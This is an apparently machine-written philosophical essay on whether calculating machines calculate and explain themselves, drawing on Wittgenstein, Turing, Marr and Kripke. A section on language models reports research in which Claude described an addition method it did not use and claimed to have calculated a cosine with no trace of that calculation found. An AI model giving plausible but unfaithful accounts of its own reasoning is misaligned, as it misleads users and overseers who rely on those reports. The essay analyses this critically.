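# Can a calculating machine that gives correct answers explain what it does?

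## What is the difference between getting an answer, explaining how it came about, and justifying it?

A person or a machine can correctly answer that 36 + 59 is 95 without giving any reason. Producing an answer, explaining how it came about and justifying it are different achievements. Philosophers have long distinguished them when discussing human action. Computer scientists now need to do the same for machines, because some machines reply in sentences when a user asks about their answers.

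Suppose a machine adds 36 and 59 in binary, which uses only the digits 0 and 1 and makes each place worth twice the place to its right. In binary, 36 is 100100 (32 + 4) and 59 is 111011 (32 + 16 + 8 + 2 + 1). The circuit works from the right. In each of the first five places, exactly one of the two numbers has a 1, so the circuit writes a 1 and carries nothing. In the sixth place, worth 32, both numbers have a 1. Two thirty-twos make 64, so the circuit writes a 0 and carries a 1 into the seventh place. The result is 1011111, which the display shows in decimal as 95.

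A pupil does the same sum on paper in columns. She adds 6 and 9, gets 15, writes 5 under the units and carries the one. Then she adds 3, 5 and the carried one, writes 9, and has 95. She and the machine each carry once, but she carries a ten and the machine carries a sixty-four. Their outputs are the same. An output is whatever a person or machine produces in response to an input, with or without a reason for it.

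### Two questions in "why 95?"

Someone who asks "why 95?" may want to know why this device printed 95. The answer is a causal explanation, which describes the processes that led to the output: the keys closed certain switches, the switches set certain voltages, and so on to the display. Or the person may want to know why 95 is right. The answer is then a justification, which gives grounds that show an answer is correct, whatever process produced it: six and nine are fifteen, thirty and fifty are eighty, and eighty and fifteen are ninety-five. The two questions are easy to confuse in the pupil's case because her column working answers both, by recording what she did and showing that the result is correct.

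For the machine, explaining an answer and justifying it are separate. The column working justifies the 95 on the display, even though no part of the machine added 6 to 9 or carried a ten. If the wire that takes the carry from the sixth place to the seventh breaks, the circuit is left with 011111 and the display shows 31. An engineer can explain that output switch by switch, as completely as the earlier one, but nothing justifies it, because 36 and 59 do not make 31. A display jammed at 95 would show the right answer to 36 + 59, and the column working would justify that answer, although the numbers on the keys had no effect on it.

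| | The display shows 95 | The display shows 31 |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer has traced the cause | Explained (a sound circuit, or a jammed display) and justified by the column working | Explained (a broken carry wire), with no justification to be had |
| Nobody has opened the machine | Justified by the column working, cause unknown | Neither explained nor justified |

A user who knows that the circuit adds correctly has good grounds to believe 95 without checking it. But to show that it adds correctly, someone has to reason about sums, not just describe how the circuit works. A list of voltages alone would not show whether 95 or 31 is the right answer.

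Researchers in artificial intelligence use "justification" in much the same way. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a definition in which a justification explains why a decision is good, and may or may not do so by explaining how the decision was made.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* makes a similar distinction between the reasons that justify an action, the reasons that the agent takes to favour it and acts on, and the reasons that explain it. Othello's belief that Desdemona has been unfaithful explains why he kills her, but nothing justifies the killing. In another of the entry's examples, a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the government may instead have acted because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Philosophers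 still dispute whether a person's reasons are also causes of what she does. Explanation and justification are distinct on either view, because showing that a thought caused the pupil to write 95 does not show that 95 is right.

Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose remarks on rules and calculation underlie much of this subject, wrote that "Giving a reason is like giving a calculation", in a passage of the *Blue Book* that *The Chain of Reasons* discusses. A calculation sets out steps that lead to a result, and anyone who knows arithmetic can go through them and object to one, which nobody can do with a voltage. It is open to doubt whether the binary machine can offer anything like these steps. The philosophers Bennett and Hacker, quoted in the blog post *do computers compute? do calculators calculate?*, hold that it produces the results "without any calculation".

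"Why" can also refer to the reason a machine's operation suits its task. Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued that a full understanding of a device that processes information needs three levels, and used a supermarket cash register as his example. The top level covers what the register does, which is add, and why addition is the right operation for a bill. The middle level covers the choice of numerals and of an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for getting from input to output. The bottom level is the hardware. The laws of addition belong to the top level and hold in any notation. The binary machine and the pupil differ at the middle level. Cash registers usually use decimal numerals and carry when a sum exceeds 9, so a child adding in columns may, as Marr observed, be using the same algorithm as the register in the local shop, on very different hardware.

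Marr answers "why addition?" by appealing to the customs of shopping. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase should not change its price. The total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are sorted into two piles, and returning an item for a refund should bring its cost back to zero. Marr calls it a theorem that these conditions define addition. That is too strong, since a register that restarted from zero at every hundred pounds would also satisfy them, but they do rule out multiplication, which would make a loaf and nothing cost nothing. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, stress that this part of the account requires looking outside the device, to its task and surroundings. It therefore belongs with justification, but it justifies the choice of addition for the job, while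 arithmetic justifies 95 as the correct answer once that choice is made.

### What a machine's own account can be an account of

A self-explanation is a system's own statement, in words, of how or why it produced an output. It can address either question, and can succeed at one while failing at the other. Suppose the pupil copied 95 from her neighbour and, when the teacher asks, recites the column working. Her statement justifies the answer but is false as an account of how she got it. If she admits to copying, she truthfully explains how she got 95 but gives no arithmetical grounds for it. A machine can also correctly report how it got an answer without justifying it. An engineer could fit the faulty adder with a self-test that prints "carry line open" beside the 31, and the message would correctly state what caused the wrong answer.

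Wittgenstein's other description of giving a reason, which *The Chain of Reasons* also quotes, is showing "a way which leads to this action". This could be a way that the speaker did not take. Some writers on language models think that nobody should ask for more than this. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who complain that such models cannot explain themselves confuse explaining with tracing a mechanism. On this view, people want reasons that would make sense of the answer if they were true, and a model can supply those.

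This is right as a claim about justification. The teacher can check whether 95 is correct without knowing anything about anybody's neurons. But it doesn't explain how the answer came about, and people often have a practical interest in knowing that. Voters who ask why the government taxed sugary drinks want to know the reason it acted on, even if some other reason would have justified the tax. And a teacher who believes that the pupil carried the one will expect her to manage 47 + 38 tomorrow, but that expectation has little basis if she copied the answer.

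### Language models and their written working

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. It answers a question one word or part of a word at a time, basing each on all the text before it. Nobody designs an adding circuit for it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude, the company's own model, learned from text without being given any mathematical algorithms, yet adds 36 and 59 correctly, by a different method from the one it describes. The designer of a calculator can explain a faulty output from the circuit diagram. No such diagram exists for what a language model has learned, so its developers have to investigate it much as biologists investigate an organism. Unlike a calculator, a language model can also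 be asked why it gave an answer, and it will reply as readily as it answers the sum.

A model can explain its answer in a chain of thought, which it writes before the final answer, or in an after-the-fact explanation, which it gives once it has answered. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats chains of thought as a distinct form of explanation, usually more structured than other explanations in ordinary language and set out step by step.

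The order matters because the model predicts its answer from text that includes its chain of thought, so the chain of thought can change the answer, while an explanation written afterwards can't. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes the later explanation as the product of a separate computation, a further run of the model that takes the finished answer as part of its input. The model may contain information about what drove the answer, but the later run isn't guaranteed to use it. That run could build a reasonable story from the answer alone, like the pupil who works out afterwards how 95 must have come about.

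*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested three language models on choices from an experiment on affordable housing. When the models had to give a rationale before answering, between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices changed. Text written before an answer can evidently be one of its causes. That does not make the text an accurate account of why the model gave that answer, since the model may also respond to something in the question that the text leaves out.

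### Faithful and plausible

Researchers therefore judge a self-explanation by two standards. It is faithful if it accurately represents what determined the output, and plausible if it sounds reasonable to people, whether or not it is faithful. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, credits the distinction to a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg.

Anthropic's study gives an example of each. It used methods that reveal part of the computation inside a model while it writes. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude's chain of thought was faithful. The researchers found activity inside the model that represented the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, which the model could not easily work out, Claude sometimes gave a result and a plausible claim to have calculated it, but the researchers found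 no trace of any such calculation. This does not prove that none took place, because Anthropic says the methods capture only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short and simple prompts. Still, the same methods did find the intermediate step in the square-root problem.

Neither standard determines whether the answer is correct. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a model may give a wrong answer with a faithful account of the reasoning behind it, as the adder with the self-test does. A convincing explanation, conversely, may leave out whatever influenced the answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites work in which models' explanations systematically failed to describe the factors behind their decisions.

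How much an unfaithful explanation matters depends on whether the reader can check it as a justification. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments to weigh, but also warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. For 36 + 59, that warning is too strict. If a model writes out correct column working that played no part in its answer, a reader can still check the columns and be sure that the answer is 95. A patient usually cannot check a model's reasons for a diagnosis in this way, so she has to trust that they guided the diagnosis. If they did not, she has been reassured by reasons that had nothing to do with it.

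Whether a calculating machine that gives correct answers can explain what it does is thus a question about both what causes its answers and what justifies them. A pocket calculator that prints 95 can't give any reasons for it. A language model usually can, but its reasons may not describe how it reached the answer.

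## Does a calculating machine calculate?

A pupil who adds 36 and 59 in columns is calculating, but it is less clear whether a calculating machine that prints the same answer is too. Wittgenstein asked this question in Part V of *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, a selection from notes he wrote between 1937 and 1944. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing had described precisely what a person does when working out a number by rule, and designed an imaginary machine to do the same. Turing attended Wittgenstein's lectures in Cambridge in 1939, and commentators still disagree about how far Wittgenstein was arguing against him.

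### The machine that nobody made

In section 2 of Part V, Wittgenstein imagines a calculating machine that has come into existence by accident. Somebody presses its keys without meaning to, or an animal walks over them, and the machine gives the correct product of 25 and 20. Its mechanism could be identical to that of a manufactured calculator. Only the surroundings are missing, since nobody built the machine for a purpose or set it a problem, and nobody will do anything with the result.

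Wittgenstein writes that "it is essential to mathematics that its signs are also employed in mufti", meaning in civilian clothes, outside mathematics. A shopkeeper who counts 25 crates uses the numeral 25 in this way. Such uses give the signs their meaning, and without them multiplication would only be a game with signs. Wittgenstein compares this game to rearranging chairs, which isn't drawing a conclusion unless the arrangements already serve as some kind of language.

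In *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI* (2002, first published in 1998), Shanker illustrates this with shares. Someone who owns 25 shares at $20 each has $500 invested. If anyone asks why, the owner replies that 25 × 20 = 500 rather than fetching the certificates and counting them out. If nobody ever used the equation to justify an answer in this way, it would be just an interesting pattern, like one on wallpaper.

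Even whether 500 is the right answer depends on how people use the signs. Programmers often write numbers in hexadecimal, where the second place from the right counts sixteens instead of tens. In that notation, 25 and 20 stand for 37 and 32, and their product is 1,184, written 4A0, so a machine that shows 500 has made a mistake. The people who use a calculator settle which notation it works in, but nobody has settled that for a machine that an animal has trodden on once. A defender of the machine could fairly answer that its other outputs would settle the notation, since a device that gives 10 for 9 + 1 fits decimal and not hexadecimal. But this shows only that the machine acts in accordance with the rules of decimal arithmetic, meaning that its behaviour fits them. It gives no reason to treat an output that departs from those rules as a mistake. The philosopher Saul Kripke later pressed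 this difficulty with the example of machines that malfunction.

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Producing signs is calculating only if the signs also have a use outside mathematics, which gives them their meaning.
2. The signs that the accidental machine produces have no such use.
3. Therefore the accidental machine does not calculate, although its mechanism is sound and its output is right.

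Wittgenstein states the first premise and describes a case to fit the second, but leaves the conclusion to the reader. His wording doesn't settle it either, since the accidental machine "calculates" the product in the translation Shanker quotes but merely produces it in the one Raleigh gives in *Wittgenstein’s Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*.

In Section 3, Wittgenstein describes a human calculating machine, a person trained to read through the proofs of a logical system such as Bertrand Russell's, who nods after every correctly drawn conclusion and shakes their head and stops at a mistake. He adds that one could imagine this creature as "otherwise perfectly imbecile". It sorts correct steps from incorrect ones but may have no use for the signs beyond this exercise. The example suggests that a human being could lack whatever the accidental machine lacks. Wittgenstein also uses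 the word "calculating" freely here, writing that the creature "stopped calculating".

### Machines found in nature

The people in section 4 find calculating machines in nature and cannot open their cases. They know nothing of calculation, but they use the machines to make predictions, much as other people use calculation. Suppose one of them has 25 sacks with 20 apples in each. She presses the keys, reads 500, and expects to count 500 apples. She trusts the machine as a sailor trusts a barometer, because its readings have usually come true. Wittgenstein writes that for them "manipulating these queer objects is experimenting".

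In this case, unlike that of the accidental machine, the signs have a use outside mathematics. But the people lack the idea that a particular result has to come out. If the box shows 480, a person who can multiply knows that it has gone wrong before anyone counts an apple. If the count also comes to 480, she concludes that somebody has miscounted or that some apples are missing. The people with the sealed boxes can only wait to see which readings come true. They may decide that a box has become unreliable, but they have no grounds for saying what it should have shown.

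Wittgenstein's own text is briefer. He writes that these people lack concepts we have, and asks what takes their place. He then considers a mechanism whose movement can serve as a proof in geometry. Someone who merely turns its wheel isn't proving anything, and he suggests that the same is true of someone who makes and rearranges signs, even if the result could be seen as a proof. Commentators draw from this a second requirement for calculation, of a kind philosophers call normative. The people involved must treat the result as correct or incorrect by a standard, and not just as what happened to appear.

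### Turing's human computer

When Turing published "On Computable Numbers" in 1936, a computer was a person who carried out calculations. He wanted to say exactly which numbers such a person could work out by following fixed rules. In the first two sections, he compares a man computing a number to a machine that can be in only a finite number of conditions, which he calls m-configurations. The tape running through the machine is divided into squares that can each hold a symbol, and the machine scans one square at a time. Turing describes the machine as "directly aware" of only the symbol in that square, though he qualifies the phrase with "so to speak".

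Turing defends his comparison of a human computer to a machine in section 9. He argues that her work divides into operations so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further, such as changing one symbol or shifting her attention to a nearby square. The symbols she is looking at and her "state of mind" determine each operation and the state of mind that follows it. An engineer can then build a machine with one m-configuration for each of her states of mind, and it will go through the same steps.

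Column addition can serve as an example. The pupil needs only two states of mind, "nothing to carry" and "carrying one". To add 36 and 59, she does the following:

| State of mind | Digits she sees | Digit she writes | Next state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to carry | 6 and 9 | 5 | Carrying one |
| Carrying one | 3 and 5 | 9 | Nothing to carry |

Someone adding two numbers column by column can follow a short rule. Let *a* and *b* be the digits in the column, and let *c* be 1 if she is carrying and 0 if she isn't. She writes the remainder when *a* + *b* + *c* is divided by 10, and carries one if the sum is 10 or more. A machine doesn't need this rule if its designer gives it a table of every case. If each pair of digits counts as a single symbol, the machine needs only two m-configurations, one for carrying and one for not carrying. There are 100 possible pairs, so the table has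 200 lines, plus two for when the columns run out. The machine can do any sum of this kind by looking up one line after another.

Turing's claim, together with similar work by the logician Alonzo Church, became known as the Church–Turing thesis. It holds that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could complete by following fixed steps, without insight or ingenuity.

### "Humans who calculate"

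In 1947, Wittgenstein commented on Turing's paper in a note now in *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology*: "Turing's 'Machines'. These machines are humans who calculate." At first sight, this seems backwards. Shanker points out that Turing seems to have described human calculation in mechanical terms so that he could then describe machines in human terms. One would therefore expect Wittgenstein to complain that Turing's humans are really machines.

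Shanker solves the puzzle by separating the mathematics in Turing's paper from its philosophy. The mathematical result is that people can encode in binary the procedure for working out a function and build a machine to run through the code. This result doesn't depend on whether the machine "scans" symbols or is "aware" of them. The philosophical claim, which Turing defends in section 9, is that a person who computes is comparable to such a machine. On Shanker's reading, Wittgenstein objects only to the philosophy, because "the concept of calculation cannot be separated from its essential normativity".

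After seeing 6 and 9, the pupil ought to carry one, and if she forgets, she has made a mistake. The machine goes into whichever state its construction puts it in. If the designer gets one of the addition table's 200 lines wrong, the machine will carry out that line as smoothly as the rest, and only someone who compares the table with addition can say that the line is wrong. Matching the pupil's states of mind with the machine's configurations therefore reproduces the order of her steps but not the standard that makes them right or wrong, so it does not make the machine a participant in the practice of calculating.

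Wittgenstein had made a similar point in the early 1930s, in a passage Raleigh discusses, about the pianola, a piano that plays from a punched paper roll. The holes in the roll produce notes, but in a pianola in bad condition the same holes produce hisses and bangs. To say that the holes mean only the notes, one has to say that they mean what they would produce in an instrument in good condition, which is one that plays the right notes. One can't tell from the mechanism alone which notes those are.

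Shanker's evidence that Wittgenstein aimed this argument at Turing is indirect. Wittgenstein owned an offprint of "On Computable Numbers", but he doesn't mention Turing in the passages about the accidental machine and the sealed boxes. Shanker acknowledges that the published lectures of 1939 contain no overt discussion of the matter, although Turing was a prominent member of the audience. In the note of 1947, Wittgenstein goes on to discuss games whose rules lead to nonsensical instructions, such as the order "Go on in the same way" given to someone who has got into a circle. This remark is about what rules can achieve and has no obvious connection with whether machines meet human standards.

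Shanker (1987), in *Wittgenstein versus Turing on the nature of Church's thesis*, claimed that Turing took his 1936 thesis to entail mechanism, roughly the view that the mind works as a Turing machine does. Proudfoot and Copeland, in *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind*, reply that it does not, and that there is no reason to think Turing believed it did. The Church–Turing thesis covers only what somebody could calculate by a step-by-step procedure, and whether the brain's behaviour can be calculated that way is an empirical question. In his 1936 paper, Turing also proved that no Turing machine can produce certain infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, so he could have described a brain that no such machine could match. He did think that the brain was a computing machine, but he held this as a conjecture.

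This objection also applies to Shanker's later book, which repeats the claim. It weakens his account of Turing but does not undermine the argument about calculation. Proudfoot and Copeland give an example that supports that argument by showing that something can behave exactly as a calculation predicts without calculating. Astronomers can calculate the path of a planet, but nobody thinks the planet works through a procedure to find out where to go next.

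Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, rejects the view that Wittgenstein and Turing were opponents. She thinks Turing's paper centers on a language-game, Wittgenstein's term for a small, self-contained activity in which words have a use. In this one, people follow a table of rules step by step without needing to think about it. Floyd argues that Turing most likely took the idea from Wittgenstein's *Brown Book*, which discusses how to train people to use tables. She thinks Turing's insight is expressed in the remark that his machines are humans who calculate, and that readers go wrong when they forget this and imagine that the rules run by themselves. Ray Monk, Wittgenstein's biographer, has heard her argument and is still unconvinced.

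Floyd's reading of that one sentence is simpler than Shanker's. The computer in Turing's section 9 is a human being, and Wittgenstein says so, whereas Shanker needs a further argument to turn the sentence into a criticism. Floyd and Shanker are closer on calculation itself than their accounts of Turing and Wittgenstein suggest. Both deny that a machine's steps amount to following rules independently of what people do with signs.

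### The machine in the drawing

Floyd and others have also looked for signs of Turing in sections 193 and 194 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein's main later work. There Wittgenstein describes how a machine can seem to contain all its future movements from the start. He suggests that people who think this forget that its parts might bend, break off or melt, and that they are treating the machine, or a drawing of it, as a symbol of how it works.

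An engineer's drawing of a piston shows how this happens. Suppose a 5-centimetre rod joins the piston to a 3-centimetre crank, and the piston moves along a line through the crank's axle. When the crank is at right angles to that line, the piston must be 4 centimetres from the axle, because 3² + 4² = 5². If someone builds the mechanism and measures 4.1 centimetres, the engineer will say that the rod has stretched or a joint is loose, rather than revise the geometry. The rod cannot stretch in the drawing, because she uses the drawing as a rule for how the parts should move.

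Kripke took the machine-as-symbol to be an abstract computer program, as opposed to the physical machine that runs it. Gandon (2019), in *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise*, argues that Wittgenstein was thinking of mechanical linkages. Wittgenstein's examples are a pin in a socket and, in a related passage, a crank and slider. In 1930, years before Turing's paper, he had already described the drawing of a piston as the expression of a rule. In his 1939 lectures he identified the science he had in mind as kinematics, which works out how the parts of a machine move on the assumption that they are perfectly rigid. Wittgenstein had trained as an engineer and knew the work of Franz Reuleaux, who made kinematics independent of the rest of mechanics by turning that assumption into a rule. Gandon thinks that Wittgenstein was criticizing the philosophical temptation to suppose that every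 rule contains its applications the way a kinematic drawing contains its movements, and that he did not object to Reuleaux.

Floyd argues from the date of the passage. Wittgenstein first drafted it after a discussion group with Turing and their friend Alister Watson in the summer of 1937, and Floyd has no doubt that Wittgenstein was responding to Turing's paper. Gandon accepts that Turing may have influenced Wittgenstein at this time, but not that the word "machine" refers to a computer. Both could be right, since Turing may have prompted a passage whose examples came from Wittgenstein's engineering days. But Gandon has better evidence for what the word means, because it comes from the passage itself and closely related passages, while Floyd's concerns the circumstances in which Wittgenstein wrote it.

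Under either interpretation, these sections do not prove that computers cannot calculate, but they do expose an easy confusion about calculators. The statement "It can't give 31 for 36 + 59" is true of the design, which people use as a rule for what the device should do, but false of the device on the desk, whose carry wire may break. The passage about sealed boxes draws on the same science, since the mechanism with the wheel is a kinematic proof only for someone who uses its movement as one.

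### Turing's reply

In 1933 Wittgenstein told his students that the sentence "a machine thinks" seemed somehow nonsensical. Engineers could investigate whether a machine could liquefy a gas by trying to build one, but he suggested that asking whether a machine could think was more like asking whether the number 3 has a colour. Shanker supposes that Turing's 1950 test was a reply to this in Wittgenstein's own style. In the test, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a machine and a human being, and tries to tell which is which. On this reading, Turing's reply is that people judge whether somebody thinks by what they observe him say and do. Nothing rules out in advance applying the same criteria to a machine, and whether it meets them is then a question of fact.

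Proudfoot and Copeland examine what passing Turing's test would prove. Turing introduces the test with a game in which a man tries to pass as a woman. A man who succeeds is still not a woman, so Turing can't have assumed that whatever behaves like a certain kind of thing is that kind of thing. They adopt the philosopher Justin Leiber's suggestion that a man who succeeds must have managed to think like a woman. Similarly, a machine that passes as human must be able to think like a human. Its conversation is then evidence that it thinks, though such evidence may mislead. They mention ELIZA, an early conversation program, as an alleged counter-example.

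Turing's criterion concerns thinking, but his demand that people and machines be judged by the same criteria can be applied to calculating too. When a teacher judges that a pupil is calculating, she considers more than the answer, which the pupil may have copied. She notices whether the pupil can use the result to give change, can see that 31 must be wrong, and can do the sum another way if asked. A pocket calculator does none of this, so using the same criteria does not show that it calculates. But using them makes it harder to rule out every possible machine, because one that did these things in the right circumstances would meet the standards people apply to the pupil.

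Wittgenstein himself seems to have taken this point seriously. In the early 1930s he asked, "if thinking consists only in writing or speaking, why shouldn't a machine do it?" In the *Investigations* he wrote that we say something thinks only if it is a human being or like one. Proudfoot and Copeland take him to hold that machines are unlike human beings in every way that matters, so talk of thinking machines makes sense only as make-believe, like talk of what a doll is thinking. Raleigh disagrees, because he takes being like a human being to mean, above all, showing regular and intelligible connections between what one says and what one does. He concludes that Wittgenstein was open to the idea that an inorganic machine could really think or calculate, given the right surroundings and history.

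### Who has to use the signs?

The three sections of the *Remarks* favour Raleigh's conclusion, at least for calculating. The example of the accidental machine keeps the mechanism but removes its surroundings, so it can show that a sound mechanism and a right answer are not enough. To show that no machine could calculate, Wittgenstein would have had to put a machine into a full life with numbers and argue that something was still missing. He doesn't attempt this in sections 2 to 4, and in section 3 he gives the machine's part to a human being. His argument about calculation therefore shows only that a machine outside every practice does not calculate. Proudfoot and Copeland may be right about his opinion of thinking machines, but that opinion rests on further remarks about what minds and human beings are like.

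The calculator on a shop counter is part of a practice. The 500 on its display is the price of 25 crates, and the customer pays it. Wittgenstein requires that the signs have a use, but doesn't say who has to use them. If the shopkeeper's use is enough, her calculator calculates. The accidental machine would then begin to calculate on the day she started using it, with no change inside it. A pebble becomes a draughts piece in the same way, when two players start using it as one.

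A draughts piece does not play draughts. If calculating is more like playing than like being a piece, then whoever calculates must be able to use the signs herself. A clerk who multiplies figures all day without knowing what they are for still calculates, because she can also work out what her shopping will cost. A pocket calculator does not use its numerals in this way, and the shopkeeper calculates with it as she might with an abacus. Wittgenstein's remark about the wheel supports this stricter view. The person turning the wheel isn't proving anything, even though someone else could see a proof in its movement, so what others use a performance for isn't always what the performer is doing.

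Even the stricter view excludes pocket calculators because of what they cannot do, not because they are machines. Proudfoot and Copeland collect from the *Investigations* and other writings Wittgenstein's conditions for following a rule, which means acting with the rule as one's standard. The rule-follower must act within an established custom, in a society of people who follow rules. Her actions must result from training in what she ought to do, and she must judge what she and others do as right or wrong. None of these conditions concerns what the rule-follower is made of.

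Turing himself hoped to train machines. In a 1948 report, he described networks of simple, neuron-like units, connected largely at random, which a teacher could organise by interfering with them in a way that imitated education. He hoped to let such a network run for a time and then check its progress, like a school inspector. Such training could lead a network to give the right answers, but the network would meet Wittgenstein's conditions only if it also came to treat some answers as right and others as mistakes.

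## What do teaching, correcting and giving reasons add to right answers?

A child who writes 2, 4, 6, 8 acts in accordance with the rule "add 2", and so does a mechanical counter whose wheel moves on two places at each click. To follow the rule, the child must also treat it as a standard she can appeal to when she explains, justifies or corrects what she has written. Comparing her paper with the counter's dial doesn't reveal this difference, because both show the same four numbers. Wittgenstein looks for it by describing how a pupil learns, in a long series of remarks that begins at section 143 of *Philosophical Investigations*.

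### The pupil who goes wrong after 1000

The lesson starts with a simpler task than addition, in which a pupil copies the digits from 0 to 9 after his teacher writes them down. At first she may have to guide his hand. Left to himself, he might write them in no order, and then the teaching can go no further. Or he might make a systematic mistake, such as copying every other digit or swapping neighbours to get 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. She may be able to wean him off this mistake. Wittgenstein warns that no sharp line separates a systematic mistake from a random one, though the teacher will be tempted to say that a pupil who makes a systematic mistake has understood wrongly. Once the pupil has the digits in order, she shows him how they recur in the units and then in the tens, after which he may or may not carry on by himself.

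Wittgenstein sets no point that the pupil must reach before the teacher can say he has mastered the system. The pupil must be right often, not just once in a hundred attempts. One might object that mastery is a state inside the pupil, and that writing numbers only applies it. Wittgenstein replies with another example. A writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B looks for the law of the series. After A writes 19, B tries the formula *n*² + *n* − 1, and the next number, 29, confirms it. B might instead notice that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or simply recognise the series and write 41. In each case he may say "Now I can go on."

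The formula could have come into B's head without his understanding it, for example if he had overheard it and knew no algebra. The circumstances justify him in saying that he can go on, for instance that he has learned algebra and used such formulas before. Wittgenstein suggests calling B's words a signal, and says we judge whether he used it rightly by what he goes on to do.

In section 185 the first pupil has learned to count and to continue a series at the order "+1" or "+2", and has done exercises and passed tests up to 1000. The teacher now asks him to continue "+2" past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She tells him to look at how he began, and he answers that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples is useless, since he agrees with all of them. It seems to come naturally to him to understand the order as others would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000,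 6 up to 3000". If he started from 0, his first 500 steps fit both the teacher's rule and his own.

The teacher can truthfully say that she meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000, because she would have said so if anyone had asked. But she had not thought of that step in advance, or of writing 1868 after 1866. If she explains that he was always to write the next number but one, she gives him another sentence, which he may also interpret in his own way. Wittgenstein draws a paradox from this in section 201. If some interpretation can make any step accord with a rule, another can make it conflict, and then "accord" and "conflict" no longer mean anything. He concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, which people show in what they call obeying the rule and going against it.

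Teaching gives the pupil this kind of grasp. The teacher shows him examples and he does them after her, while she encourages him, shows what she expects, and accepts or rejects what he writes. Wittgenstein insists that she gives the pupil every explanation she could give herself, so she isn't hiding a deeper understanding that he has to guess. When she corrects him, he learns that 1004 is wrong, and not just that she would have written something else.

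Malcolm (1989), in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, quotes a passage from *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* that shows how much rule-following depends on this background. One chimpanzee scratches a figure in the earth and another scratches a row of the same figures. Whatever goes on in their minds, the first has not given a rule and the second is not following one. Suppose instead that an observer had seen one of them teach the other through demonstrations, imitation, failed and successful attempts, rewards and punishments. If the trained animal then continued figures it had never seen before, Wittgenstein would say that one chimpanzee writes down rules and the other follows them, even though the marks could look the same as in the first case.

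In section 198, Wittgenstein raises the objection that training is also a cause of what the pupil does, and so may add nothing to a causal explanation. Training explains how people came to react to a signpost as they do, but not what following it consists in. He says that following a signpost also requires a custom, a regular use of signposts. The pupil's history explains why he wrote 1004 after 1000 as well as it would have explained 1002, and only the custom of adding makes 1004 a mistake.

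### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a problem about addition in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He did not claim to be reporting Wittgenstein exactly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* quotes his description of it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out as follows. Suppose that a woman has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

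*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 55 and 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

The sceptic says that she should answer 5 if she wants to go on using "plus" as she did before. He accepts that 68 and 57 make 125 and that she remembers her past sums perfectly, but he asks what makes it true that she was adding in those sums and not quadding.

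A pupil who has already answered 95 to 36 + 59 can refute this particular suggestion, because 59 is not less than 57 and quus would have given 5. But if the sceptic changes 57 to 100, his function again fits everything in her exercise book. Anyone has added only a finite number of pairs, so he can always set the limit above the largest number she has met.

She may reply that she learned a method, not a list of answers. She could put 68 marbles and 57 marbles in a heap and count them. Kripke's sceptic then proposes that by "count" she has always meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it normally, unless somebody made it by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5. Any instruction she has memorized consists of words, and he can reinterpret those too. It doesn't help that addition is a simpler hypothesis than quaddition. Simplicity can help someone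 choose between two possible facts, but the sceptic complains that nobody has produced a fact for either hypothesis to describe.

Kripke calls the suggestion about quus wild and does not expect anyone to believe it. He uses it to ask what sort of fact would rule it out. That fact would have to settle that she meant plus and not quus, and show how she is justified in answering 125. If it only made her say 125, as a jammed display makes a calculator show 95, it would explain her answer without giving her a reason for it.

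### Which outputs are the malfunctions?

One might hope to settle the matter by building a machine that does what the woman does when she calculates, and then seeing which function it computes. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets out Kripke's answer, using the transcript of a lecture he gave in 1984. Kripke was attacking functionalism, one version of which holds that mental states are related to the brain as a program's states are related to the computer that runs it.

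Burgess uses the example of "nultiplication". This gives the product of two numbers if they are both below some enormous number *N*, and 0 otherwise. *N* has to be so large that nobody ever has met, or ever will meet, an input on which multiplication and nultiplication differ. The argument then runs:

1. Every physical machine has limited storage and eventually breaks down, so none gives the product of every pair of numbers.
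2. Whoever says that a machine multiplies must therefore mean that it would give the product if nothing went wrong.
3. For something to go wrong is for the machine to do something other than what it should do. Physics does not say what a machine should do, so an event can only be a malfunction relative to some program.
4. To pick out the malfunctions, one must therefore already know which program the machine is meant to carry out.
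5. The machine's physical behaviour alone cannot settle which function it computes.

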